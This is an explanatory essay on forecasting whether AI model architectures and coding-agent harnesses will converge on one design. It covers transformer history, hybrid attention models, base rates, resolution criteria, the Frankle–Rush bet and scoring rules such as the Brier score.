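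In the fields scored "no", users mostly wanted different things. Two-stage object detectors, which first propose regions of an image and then classify them, were usually more accurate. One-stage detectors, which do both in one pass, were usually faster, so both kinds remained in use. Reinforcement-learning researchers likewise choose one method when they can easily run many simulated attempts and another when they can run only a few attempts.

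Most winning designs took one to four years to go from breakthrough to majority use. These figures make convergence look faster than it is, because people recognise a breakthrough only in hindsight. Convolutional networks, for example, were reading handwritten digits in 1989, more than twenty years before they won the ImageNet contest.

### How the transformer took over text

In the mid-2010s most language researchers used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size, so details of long sentences tended to get lost. In 2014 researchers working on translation added attention, which gives a network direct access to every earlier word. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) points out that attention began as a complement to recurrent networks. In 2017 Google researchers removed the recurrence,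 kept the attention and called the result the transformer.

In a transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query q describes what the token is looking for, and the key k what it offers to others. The weight that a token gives to token i is:

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / sum of exp(q · kⱼ / √d) over all tokens j it can see

Here d is the length of the lists. The output is the average of the values, weighted by w. If a token attends to two others and the scores inside the exponentials are 2 and 0, the weights are 88% and 12%.

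A recurrent network has to process the tokens of a text one after another. Within a layer, a transformer doesn't have to wait for the previous token's result, so a graphics chip can process all the tokens of a training text at once. However, the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store the key and value of every token while it generates text.

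The transformer displaced a design that had also looked like a winner. In 2017 the Stanford researcher Christopher Manning described a near-consensus in language processing on using a bidirectional LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, for every task. Within about two years the leading systems were transformers, so a 2017 forecast that LSTMs would still lead four years later would have been wrong.

The transformer has lasted much longer. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and finds their structures surprisingly similar. Developers had changed how the model encodes each token's position, let groups of queries share keys and values, and replaced the activation function with a more efficient one. According to *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the largest and most capable open-weight models up to MiniMax-M2, from late 2025, were still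 transformers.

### Models that mix attention with other layers

Since then, many developers have brought back something like the recurrent network. In the simplest form of linear attention, a layer keeps a fixed-size table S instead of a growing list of keys and values. For each new token it adds the product of the value and the key to the table, and it reads the table with the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, output = Sₜqₜ

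The table takes the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after ten, but it can't store every detail of a long text separately. Mixed models therefore keep some ordinary attention layers for exact lookups. Mamba layers, which come from a different line of research, also have a fixed-size state. A few small models use convolution layers, which combine only neighbouring tokens.

Moonshot's models show the saving. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 68.6 KiB of stored keys and values per token for Kimi K2.6, which uses attention in all 61 layers. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters but stores only 27 KiB per token, because 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention. A session of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 2.8 gigabytes with K3, compared with 7.0 with K2.6.

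Mixing attention layers with other types doesn't seem to reduce ability much. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* cites a controlled comparison of eight-billion-parameter models in which a mixture with a small share of attention layers did better than either pure form. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) reports that Kimi Linear, an earlier model with three linear layers for each attention layer, matched a version with full attention.

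Even so, developers have moved both toward and away from linear attention. MiniMax returned from linear to full attention for MiniMax-M2, then switched in June 2026 to a sparse form, in which each token attends to only a selection of earlier ones. Alibaba tried a mixed design in Qwen3-Next, a side project, and made it the basis of its main series in February 2026. The GLM series used attention alone in February, replaced most of it with linear layers in an August model, and returned to attention alone with GLM-5.4 in November.

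The gallery has fact sheets for 93 open-weight models from January to November 2026. Sorting them by how their layers handle earlier tokens gives three groups.

| Design | January–June | July–November |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the full text in every layer | 14 of 45 (31%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Attention only, with limits such as a window or a selection of tokens | 20 of 45 (44%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |
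| Attention mixed with linear-attention, Mamba or convolution layers | 11 of 45 (24%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

All 93 models use attention, and 65 (70%) use no other method to combine information from different parts of the text. Only 19 (20%) let every layer attend to the whole text, as GPT-2 did. So the transformer's share is 100%, 70% or 20%, depending on how much of the original design a model must keep to count as a transformer.

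The fall in full attention is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the rise in mixed models. Copying also explains part of that rise. Five of the 17 mixed models since July appear to reuse another developer's layers, including Nous Research's fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B and a Fireworks version of Kimi K3. If such derivatives are excluded from both periods, the share of mixed models rises only from 25% to 29%.

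The gallery also covers only a selection of models. It doesn't include Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, which Raschka's (2026) *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* counts among the ten main releases of early 2026. And it can't include closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose designs may differ.

Whether a mixed model is still a transformer affects this count, and a public wager on transformers depends on much the same question. One could call it a different design because most of its layers aren't ordinary attention. NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3 model, for example, has 48 Mamba layers and 12 attention layers.

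*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines how models that mix linear and attention layers retrieve a fact from earlier in the text. Early linear layers re-encode which token is which, and specific later ones compute the query. The attention layers then use that query to look up the answer. Retrieval therefore depends on both kinds of layer, and removing certain linear layers breaks it.

Under Murmann and Frenken's test of the core, mixed designs appear to be modified transformers, because exact lookup still depends on attention and the other layers feed it. A reader more concerned with memory use could reasonably classify them differently, since the fixed-size state affects memory use most. The score in the table is "yes" under either classification, because attention-only models make up 70% of the 2026 sample and the transformer had already completed its four years before mixed designs became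 common.

### Earlier designs for agents

Cognitive architectures are a closer precedent for agent systems than any kind of neural network. They are general designs for a mind, with parts for perception, memory, learning and choosing actions, and researchers have built them since the 1970s. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that about 300 existed. The two researchers found 195 named in surveys and online sources, and studied the 84 that had a working program, at least one practical use and several peer-reviewed papers. Forty-nine of those were still active.

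Kotseruba and Tsotsos sort the 84 architectures into symbolic ones, which apply rules to symbols; emergent ones, which work more like neural networks; and hybrids of the two. Symbolic designs were popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and most new architectures after 2000 were hybrids. The field did converge at this level, but "hybrid" only means that a system combines both approaches. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found persistent disagreement about goals, structure and operation. No single architecture came near a majority, so the field counts as a "no".

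The survey probably makes the architectures look more alike than they were. Publications often didn't show whether an ability belonged to the architecture or only to one program built on it, so the survey credits the architecture in both cases. For instance, Soar had no real perception system for physical sensors, but Rosie, an agent built on Soar, did. Someone comparing harnesses would make the same error by counting an optional add-on as part of the harness.

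A year later, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom (2017) proposed a "standard model of the mind" with a central working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and modules for perception and movement. They based it on agreement among three architectures, ACT-R, Soar and Sigma. Each of the three researchers had worked on at least one of these architectures. Three architectures are under 4% of Kotseruba and Tsotsos's 84, and about 1% of the estimated total.

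Bello and Bringsjord's objection to the proposal, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, applies equally well to agent systems. They argue that matching the boxes and arrows in architecture diagrams doesn't demonstrate convergence. For example, ACT-R and Soar both have a working memory, but each ACT-R buffer holds only one item, while Soar's working memory has no limit. ACT-R has to fetch facts one at a time before its rules can use them, whereas Soar's rules can match against everything in working memory at once.

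Bello and Bringsjord ask for a proof instead. Someone would write a simple fact, such as that any number multiplied by 1 stays the same, in the notation of each of the three architectures, then show that the three versions are logically equivalent. They add that comparing the programs wouldn't work as an alternative, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always compute the same result.

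That standard is too strict for deciding a forecast. Nobody could prove that Claude Code and Codex are equivalent, and a forecaster doesn't need them to be. But the example of working memory shows that a shared label can hide differences. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) makes a related point, that the field had no conventional level of detail at which to list a mind's parts. It also warns that a premature model could push promising alternatives aside.

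Stocco, Laird and colleagues later tested the model against brain scans in *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*. A good fit would support the model as a theory of human minds, but it wouldn't show that people building artificial minds were choosing the same design.

Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, looked for common ground across a wider range of fields, including psychology, economics, control theory and neuroscience. The result has four parts:

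- **Perception** turns past observations and actions into a summary of the current situation.
- **The reactive policy** quickly chooses an action from that summary.
- **The value function** estimates how much reward will follow.
- **The transition model** predicts what each possible action would lead to, so that the agent can plan.

Sutton admits that few agents have all four fully developed. Programming agents fit Sutton's model only partly. The harness builds the summary and the language model chooses the action, but most harnesses have no separate part that estimates reward or predicts results. The language model may do some of this internally, which the source code wouldn't show.

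Both proposals include only what the fields or systems already agree on. Sutton's rule is to take "the intersection of the fields rather than the union", and *2017 Symposium*, a web page about a meeting on the standard model, explains that a part's absence often means only that researchers haven't agreed on it yet. Any group of systems that share something has a common model of this kind, so the model's existence isn't evidence that they are becoming more alike. Neither proposal therefore counts as a case in the base rate.

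One design for language-model agents has already failed to become standard. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, both from the spring of 2023, gave a model a goal and had it write and work through its own list of tasks. BabyAGI also reordered the list after each task and stored results in a vector database. AutoGPT received more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks, and a forecaster could easily have expected its design to become the standard. But BabyAGI's developer archived the original version in 2024, and most of the programming harnesses examined earlier have the model request tools directly, without a separate program to manage a task queue.

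A second group of candidates came from frameworks for building agents. In Microsoft's AutoGen, from 2023, several agents solved a problem by talking to each other, and in 2025 Microsoft began moving its users to a successor. Datadog found that the share of organisations using frameworks doubled in a year, but particular designs usually lost their lead in much less than four years.

### The base rate and how far it moves

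If k of n past cases were a "yes", Laplace's rule of succession gives (k + 1) / (n + 2) as a simple estimate of the chance that the next case will be a "yes". The rule adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", which keeps a handful of cases from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. Seven of the twelve fields score "yes", so the estimate is 8 / 14, or 57%.

The 95% interval runs from 32% to 81%. It comes from the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, assuming every rate was equally likely before the count. Other defensible choices give quite different results.

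| Choice of rule and cases | "Yes" cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated rule | 7 of 12 | 57% | 32% to 81% |
| Image generation and optimisers score "no" for lack of yearly counts | 5 of 12 | 43% | 19% to 68% |
| Broad families count as one design | 10 of 12 | 79% | 55% to 95% |
| Three more designs that led for a time count separately | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30% to 75% |
| Only the two agent cases | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1% to 71% |
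| Only the two agent cases, with broad families | 1 of 2 | 50% | 9% to 91% |

Under the looser rule in the third row, object detectors count as convolutional networks, graph networks count as one family that passes information between neighbouring points, and cognitive architectures count as hybrids. This adds 21 percentage points, more than any other change to the full list, and brings the result to 79%. That figure suits only forecasts about equally broad families, not a question about how harnesses organise their subagents.

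The two agent cases are the most similar to what the specimen forecast describes, but two is a very small sample. The 25% estimate comes mostly from the imaginary success and failure that the formula adds, and one more case would move it to 20% or 40%, depending on its outcome. The agent cases are a reason to go somewhat below 57%, but not to replace it with 25%.

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem than the formula. Kotseruba and Tsotsos noticed that surveys from the previous ten years kept covering about the same dozen of roughly three hundred architectures. A reader of those surveys would have underestimated how many designs people had tried. The twelve fields have a similar bias, because an area of research often gets a name and a history only after something in it has worked.

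Counting each field once also hides failures. TensorFlow led among software libraries before PyTorch overtook it, and the LSTM led in text, but both fields score "yes" because of later designs. The fourth row of the table adds these two as failures and diffusion models, which have led image generation since about 2022, as a success. The estimate hardly changes, but someone who had bet on the leading design in 2017 would have lost in both text and software libraries.

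The interval is also too narrow because the cases aren't independent. Convolutional networks, transformers, Adam and PyTorch all spread during the same boom in deep learning, often through the same laboratories. Galton's problem therefore applies to comparisons between fields as well as between harnesses.

The rule counts a win by any design, however long it took, whereas the specimen forecast names the winner's ingredients in advance and has to come true by the end of 2028. The chance that one particular design wins can't be higher than the chance that some design does, so 57% is closer to a ceiling than to a midpoint for that forecast.

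### Why designs converge or come apart

Hardware helped several of the winners. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits convolutional networks and transformers but not recurrent networks, which process words one after another. In 2020 the researcher Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can win because it fits the available chips rather than because it is the best. The advantage then grows because chip designers and programmers improve their products for the designs most people use.

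**Shared benchmarks** let everyone see at the same time which design is better. The 2012 ImageNet result persuaded researchers quickly because every team worked on the same images and the margin was nearly 11 percentage points. Cognitive architectures had no such benchmark. Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that each started from its own premises and assumptions, which made comparison difficult, and disagreements about structure lasted for decades.

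Reusable code and weights make popular designs easier to adopt. A team that builds on Qwen3.8-27B or Kimi K3 gets a trained model and compatible software, along with the mixture of layers that Alibaba or Moonshot chose. But developers can sometimes change a design without starting again. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and converting its 24 full-attention layers to sparse attention.

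Designs diverge when users' needs differ or a new constraint becomes important. Long agent sessions increased the memory needed to store keys and values, and developers responded by limiting attention to a window or to selected tokens, compressing the keys and values, or using linear attention layers. Small devices have different limits, and Liquid AI's models for them use convolutions in more than half of their layers, which large models rarely do.

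These forces are weaker for harnesses than for models. A harness runs mostly on ordinary processors, so graphics chips hardly favour one loop over another, and no benchmark has separated the main production harnesses as clearly as ImageNet separated methods of image recognition. Reusable code also matters less because a basic loop is so short. The strongest force towards one design is probably the training of models in the same few harnesses.

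A forecaster therefore has reason to start below 57% when estimating the chance that harnesses will converge on one way to manage context, memory or subagents. The base rate is of little use for the plain agent loop, because most of the programming harnesses already use it and the uncertainty is whether they will keep using it for four years.

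## Writing a forecast that can be settled

Someone in 2029 should be able to judge the specimen forecast true or false without asking the forecaster what its words meant. The forecaster therefore has to publish the resolution criteria with the probability.

### Listing the systems

The lists of systems in the source-code studies would be hard to reproduce. Rombaut didn't try to find every agent above a fixed threshold, and Hu used broad search terms such as "harness" and "vibe coding" before freezing the list on March 23, 2026. Anyone repeating either search would probably get a different list, which could change the outcome of a forecast about "most" systems.

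*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions that a system must meet to count as a harness. The system must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and change its surroundings, and actively manage what enters and leaves the model's context. It must also have at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

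This definition is useful, but it is a poor rule for choosing which systems the example forecast covers, because it guarantees that every system on the list has tools and a loop. Mini-SWE-agent might also fail the third question, since it only adds to its record.

Choosing systems by the job they do avoids the problem. The list could be the 20 programming agents that developers most often report using in a named annual survey. A programming agent would be any product that takes a request in ordinary language and returns changed code, and products built on the same harness would count once. The forecast would then cover only programming, so business agents and robots would need separate questions. But ranking all three kinds together would require a common measure of "leading", and it is hard to see what that would be.

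It is better to fix the rule for choosing systems today and apply it on December 1, 2028, than to freeze the list now, because some of the leaders of 2026 may have few users by 2028. The coders, who classify the systems, would then examine the versions available on December 31, with their default settings. Rombaut and Barbaste et al. classified Gemini CLI's isolation in opposite ways, and a rule about defaults would have helped to reconcile the labels.

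### The coding sheet

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) describes two schemes for dividing a harness into seven parts. One is Barbaste's, used throughout the comparisons above. The other consists of execution, tooling, context, lifecycle, observability, verification and governance, and its developers applied it to more than 170 open-source projects. Only tools and context clearly match across the two schemes. Unless the forecaster specifies in advance which scheme to use, two coders could agree on every fact about Codex and still produce results that can't be compared.

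Six features are enough for the specimen forecast.

| Feature | What the coder records | Allowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | Whether the default model accepts pictures | Yes; no |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether the model's developer has publicly reported using it | Yes; no |
| Tools and control | Who chooses the next step | The model, by requesting tools; a fixed sequence that includes tool requests; no tool requests |
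| Memory | What carries over to later sessions | Notes the system saves; only files the user writes; nothing |
| Standards | Which of MCP, SKILL.md and ACP the system supports | Any combination |
| Subagents | How the system organises them | One of the six patterns among Barbaste's eleven harnesses, counting "none"; another pattern |

Two coders should fill in the sheet separately so that their agreement can be used to check its reliability. The raw percentage can overstate reliability because some agreement happens by chance. If each coder answers "yes" for 90% of systems, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 94% raw agreement, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, the same 94% would give a kappa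 of 0.88.

The coders also shouldn't use the same language model to find evidence, since it could mislead both in the same way. A trial run on 2026 systems would reveal most of the unclear categories while the forecaster can still change them.

Closed systems need their own rule. Excluding them, as Rombaut did, would remove some of the most widely used products. The coders can instead accept documentation, public statements by the developer, and behaviour that other people can reproduce as evidence. Some systems will still be hard to classify. If 9 of the 20 systems qualify, 7 don't, and 4 are unclear, the true share is anywhere from 45% to 65%, and the answer depends on how the unclear ones are counted. Counting them as "no" is simple, but it lowers the chance that the forecast comes true, so the forecaster has to know the rule before giving a probability.

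### The judge and the fallback

Public forecasting questions handle the last step in different ways. Manifold's *When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?* relies on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists changes that don't make a model new, such as a different activation function, and allows a similar ranking to be used if the leaderboard disappears. The fallback was sensible, because Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines a transformer in detail but leaves it solely to the person who wrote the question to decide which model is the most capable, so traders have to predict that person's judgment as well as the technology.

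A forecaster can also replace a vague word with several measurements. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, define a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chip company Nvidia. Remmelt risks $5,000 to win $25,000, which implies a probability of 5 / (5 + 25), or 17%. Anyone can check the criteria, and a single unusual figure isn't enough to decide the bet. But a collapse in share prices, which many people would call a crash, wouldn't count unless revenue fell too.

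With these choices made, the specimen becomes a question like this:

> On December 31, 2028, will at least 11 of the 20 programming agents that developers most often report using have all the features named in this version? Two coders will fill in the published sheet separately, and any answer they cannot establish counts as "no". A named judge with no stake in the result will settle the coders' disagreements by March 31, 2029. If the survey used to list the agents has ended, the judge will use the most similar one. If no list can be made, the question is void.

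The threshold applies to one date, so this version drops the requirement that a dominant design last four years. The threshold also applies to whole systems, not to each feature separately.

### Three versions, answered for late 2026

The forecaster still has to replace the phrase "all the features named in this version" with a list of specific features. The forecaster can use the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied in place of the list of 20, with six counting as the majority.

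| Version | What the majority must have in common | Harnesses that qualify | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | A model that takes images and was trained with reinforcement learning, tool requests, and memory the system saves | 5 clear cases, at most 8 | Nearly true |
| Interfaces | Support for MCP, SKILL.md and ACP | 5 or 6 | Partly true |
| Organisation | The same answers for control, memory and subagents | At most 3 | False |

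Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Hermes and OpenClaw clearly meet the components version of the forecast, which needs one more system to be true. Several let the user choose the model, so this count assumes that each runs a leading model with image input and reinforcement learning. Pi and mini-SWE-agent don't qualify because they save nothing beyond the session, and Aider doesn't because it has no tool requests. OpenHands, OpenCode or Mistral Vibe could be the sixth. If the definition of memory were loosened to include instruction files written by the user, Pi would qualify through AGENTS.md and the components version would already be true.

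The interfaces version is true for MCP and SKILL.md, since at least six harnesses support both. If ACP is also required, the majority depends on Gemini CLI, whose case is unclear. Developers also may not use what a harness supports. Rombaut cites a study by Galster and colleagues of 2,926 GitHub repositories, which found that developers rarely used skills.

The organisation version fails because no pattern of subagents occurs in more than three of the eleven harnesses, and a combination that includes such a pattern can't be more common than the pattern itself. If the forecaster had required only that the model choose the next step, ten of the eleven would have qualified. A forecast of "one architecture" can therefore be nearly true, partly true or false on the same evidence, depending on how the term is defined.

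### The Frankle–Rush wager

The machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet with less detailed criteria. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027; otherwise, Rush wins.

Potts (2022) interviewed Rush about the bet that October in *Podcast episode*. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush had concluded that nothing important in their core structure had changed. The bet was on whether that would still be true five years later. Rush took the "No" side partly out of interest in S4, a state space model that works quite differently from a transformer, and partly out of optimism that a small laboratory could still invent something new.

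Even so, Rush already expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid untested designs, and chip makers build hardware for the design everyone uses. That argument is more about how research works than about which design is best.

The term "Transformer-like" was unclear from the start. When Potts asked about diffusion models, Rush wasn't sure whether one built mainly from transformer blocks would count, and said the two of them would have to work it out. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold later asked about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. One trader reported that Rush said such a model counts as long as the experts are transformers.

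Models that mix attention with other layers are the harder case. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* describes Granite 4.0, which consists mainly of Mamba-2 layers with an occasional transformer layer. Kate Soule, a director at IBM, calls it "only partially transformer-based" and a new type of architecture. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) also includes mixed designs among the challengers to pure-attention transformers. Frankle could reply that "Transformer-like" is broader than "pure".

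Three other Manifold questions use different rules for what counts as a departure from the transformer. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* defines a transformer as a model in which attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* allows a significant fusion of a transformer with other components to count as a new architecture. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, written by the AI researcher Leo Gao, requires a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. The table applies the three rules to two mixed models described earlier: Kimi K3, which has mostly linear-attention layers, and NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3, which has mostly Mamba layers.

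| Rule | Kimi K3 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of any kind does most of the mixing | Transformer | Not a transformer, going by the number of layers |
| A significant fusion counts as new | Arguable | New |
| Only a break as large as the one from recurrent networks counts | Transformer | Probably a transformer |

Such differences affect prices. In the market on a significant advancement, when the price was 27%, one Manifold trader estimated 75% because Mamba-3, a model from March 2026, seemed to meet the written criteria. The trader said that a stricter reading of those criteria would change the estimate.

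The wager also doesn't name the benchmarks, and the companies with the strongest models no longer publish their designs. If a closed model leads on January 1, Frankle and Rush may have to agree on its architecture without being able to inspect it.

### Why Metaculus and Manifold gave different probabilities

will_aldred and elifland, in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, put the wager's question to forecasters on Metaculus in May 2024. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* is a market on the same wager, where people trade with play money and the price serves as the probability.

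| Date of the record | Site | Probability that transformers still lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 16 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | 98% | 20 |

The gap between 64% and 98% is partly due to time, since the two figures are seven months apart and a challenger had far less time left in November. But Metaculus's forecast was already much higher than Manifold's in 2025. The wording can't explain the rest of the gap. Manifold's proposition is about "Transformer-like" models and Metaculus's title is about transformer models, so Manifold's should be at least as likely to come true.

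The sites also produce their numbers differently. The Metaculus figure combines the estimates of everyone who has answered the question, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes. On Manifold, the price moves only when someone trades, and people who think it is wrong may not bother to trade. Between the two Manifold records, the market gained three traders and the total traded rose from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money. A "Yes" bet in April 2026 would have made a 56% profit in under nine months if correct, but few people placed one.

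Uncertainty about the judging probably explains more of the difference. Gao's question stood at 97% in December 2025. If transformers were 97% likely to lead at the start of 2026 but only 64% likely to lead a year later, they had about a one-in-three chance of losing the lead during that year, which few traders can have believed. Gao's rules settle a doubtful case as "Yes", whereas a trader on the wager has to allow for a surprising interpretation of "Transformer-like".

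Gao's question also has a tie rule, which makes it easier to settle. Gao decides when the benchmarks are unclear, and a case too close to call counts as "Yes" because no other architecture has clearly overtaken transformers. These rules give "Yes" for the start of 2026, since the most capable open-weight models were still transformers and no rival had clearly passed the closed ones. A tie on the specimen forecast should count as "No", because its author claims that a majority shares something and should be able to show it.

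Even the higher figures need checking against each other. At one point, forecasters gave 90% on Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which was about December 2025, and 92% on the question about January 2027. The 2025 forecast should have been higher, because the later date gives a challenger more time and "transformer derived" is the broader term. The two questions had different forecasters, some of whom may not have updated old answers.

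In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, 98% looks much closer to right than 64%. All 93 open-weight models in the 2026 gallery described earlier use attention. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what counts as "Transformer-like". For Rush to win, a mixed or undisclosed design would have to lead on most benchmarks, and Frankle would have to agree that it wasn't Transformer-like.

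### From a base rate to a probability

A forecaster can now assign a probability to each version of the specimen forecast. The version about organisation is the most instructive because there is evidence both for and against it. The count of earlier fields gave a 57% chance that some design would win a lasting majority, but there were reasons to go lower for the parts of a harness. Suppose the forecaster starts at 40% for the claim that most of the 20 systems will organise subagents the same way.

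New evidence changes the odds, which are the probability divided by its complement. The forecaster multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is going to come true, divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Between April and July 2026, plan modes spread from two to all four of the big model companies' harnesses. The forecaster might expect such fast copying 80% of the time if a common design is on its way, and 40% of the time if it isn't. The ratio is 2. The odds rise from 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 to 1.33, and the probability is 1.33 / 2.33, or 57%. (It is a coincidence that this equals the base rate.)

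Under the same assumptions, if the copying had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.60, or a third, and the estimate should have fallen to 18%. A forecaster who wouldn't have lowered the estimate that far doesn't believe the ratio of 2.

The second piece of evidence is that the eleven harnesses are still spread over six patterns, with no more than three in any one. A spread this wide might occur 20% of the time if a majority were going to form by the end of 2028, and 80% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.25, which lowers the odds of a majority from 1.33 to 0.33 and the probability to 25%.

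These ratios are judgements, so the forecaster should try others. If the first were 1.5 instead of 2, the final figure would be 20%, and if it were 3, the figure would be 33%. The forecaster also mustn't count the same evidence twice. A second article about the spread of plan modes adds no new evidence, so its ratio is 1. Multiplying by 2 again would wrongly raise the estimate after the first step from 57% to 73%.

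Each version requires several things at once. The forecaster can handle this by adding one condition at a time and estimating how likely each is if the same majority already meets the earlier ones. The probabilities are then multiplied:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The table does this for the end of 2028. The inputs are again judgements, based on the evidence in the earlier comparisons.

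| Version | Conditions, each given the ones before it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Tool requests 0.99 × image input 0.97 × saved memory 0.88 × reported reinforcement learning 0.95 | 80% |
| Interfaces | MCP 0.92 × SKILL.md 0.90 × ACP 0.75 | 62% |
| Organisation | Same subagent pattern 0.25 × same control 0.98 × same kind of memory 0.60 | 15% |

The common mistake is to treat linked conditions as independent. Ignoring whether developers agree on subagents, the chance that most systems will have the same kind of memory as well as the same control might be only 30%. But if most developers have settled on one pattern of subagents, they are probably following the same products or training their models in the same harnesses, which makes agreement on memory more likely, at perhaps 60%. Using 30% instead of 60% would cut the probability of the organisation version from 15% to 7%.

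Links can also work in the other direction. If better models let developers reduce their harnesses to a loop and a shell, more systems will have the same control but fewer will save memories. Multiplying the separate probabilities would then overestimate the probability of the components version. The figure of 0.88 for saved memory leaves some room for this outcome, and it is the number in that row most worth revising as new harness versions appear.

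## Scoring the forecast

Once the judge has ruled, an assessor can compare the forecast's probability with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A scoring rule is the formula for that comparison. Forecasters mostly use two scoring rules. In the forms given here, a lower score is better.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o:

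Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so some publications report scores twice as large.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

An answer of 50% scores 0.69. There is no upper limit, so a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite score.

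The wager on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead on January 1, 2027 shows how the two rules differ. The latest Metaculus figure was 98%, and the last recorded Manifold price was 64%.

| Forecast that transformers still lead | Brier score if they do | Brier score if they don't | Logarithmic score if they do | Logarithmic score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
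| 64% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.02 |

If transformers lose their lead, the 98% forecast scores about 2.3 times as badly as the 64% forecast by the Brier rule and 3.8 times as badly by the logarithmic rule. The rules differ most for wrong forecasts made with near certainty. Raising 98% to 99.9% would hardly change the Brier score but would raise the logarithmic score from 3.9 to 6.9. The Brier score is therefore safer for a small set of questions, where one careless forecast of 100% shouldn't decide the comparison.

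The table can't show which site forecasts better, because the 98% is seven months more recent. A fair comparison would use probabilities from the same day.

### Why an honest probability scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. By the forecaster's own reckoning, the score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is:

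q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. The first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating their real belief. Someone who believes the components version of the specimen forecast has an 80% chance, but publishes 95% to sound confident, worsens their expected score from 0.160 to 0.183.

With the logarithmic rule, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is:

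(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the lowest point is again at p = q.

Statisticians call rules with this property proper, and some obvious alternatives don't have it. For example, forecasters would learn to exaggerate if the score were the plain distance between probability and outcome. Someone who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and a better score, 0.30, for reporting 100%.

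### Comparison with a reference forecast

A Brier score of 0.10 may be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. Assessors therefore compare it with the score of a reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (mean score of the forecast / mean score of the reference)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts no better than the reference have 0, and worse ones have a negative number.

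For example, *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), reports figures from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. On 57 prediction-market questions, the superforecasters had a mean Brier score of 0.083 and the market prices had 0.100, so the superforecasters' skill relative to the market was 17%.

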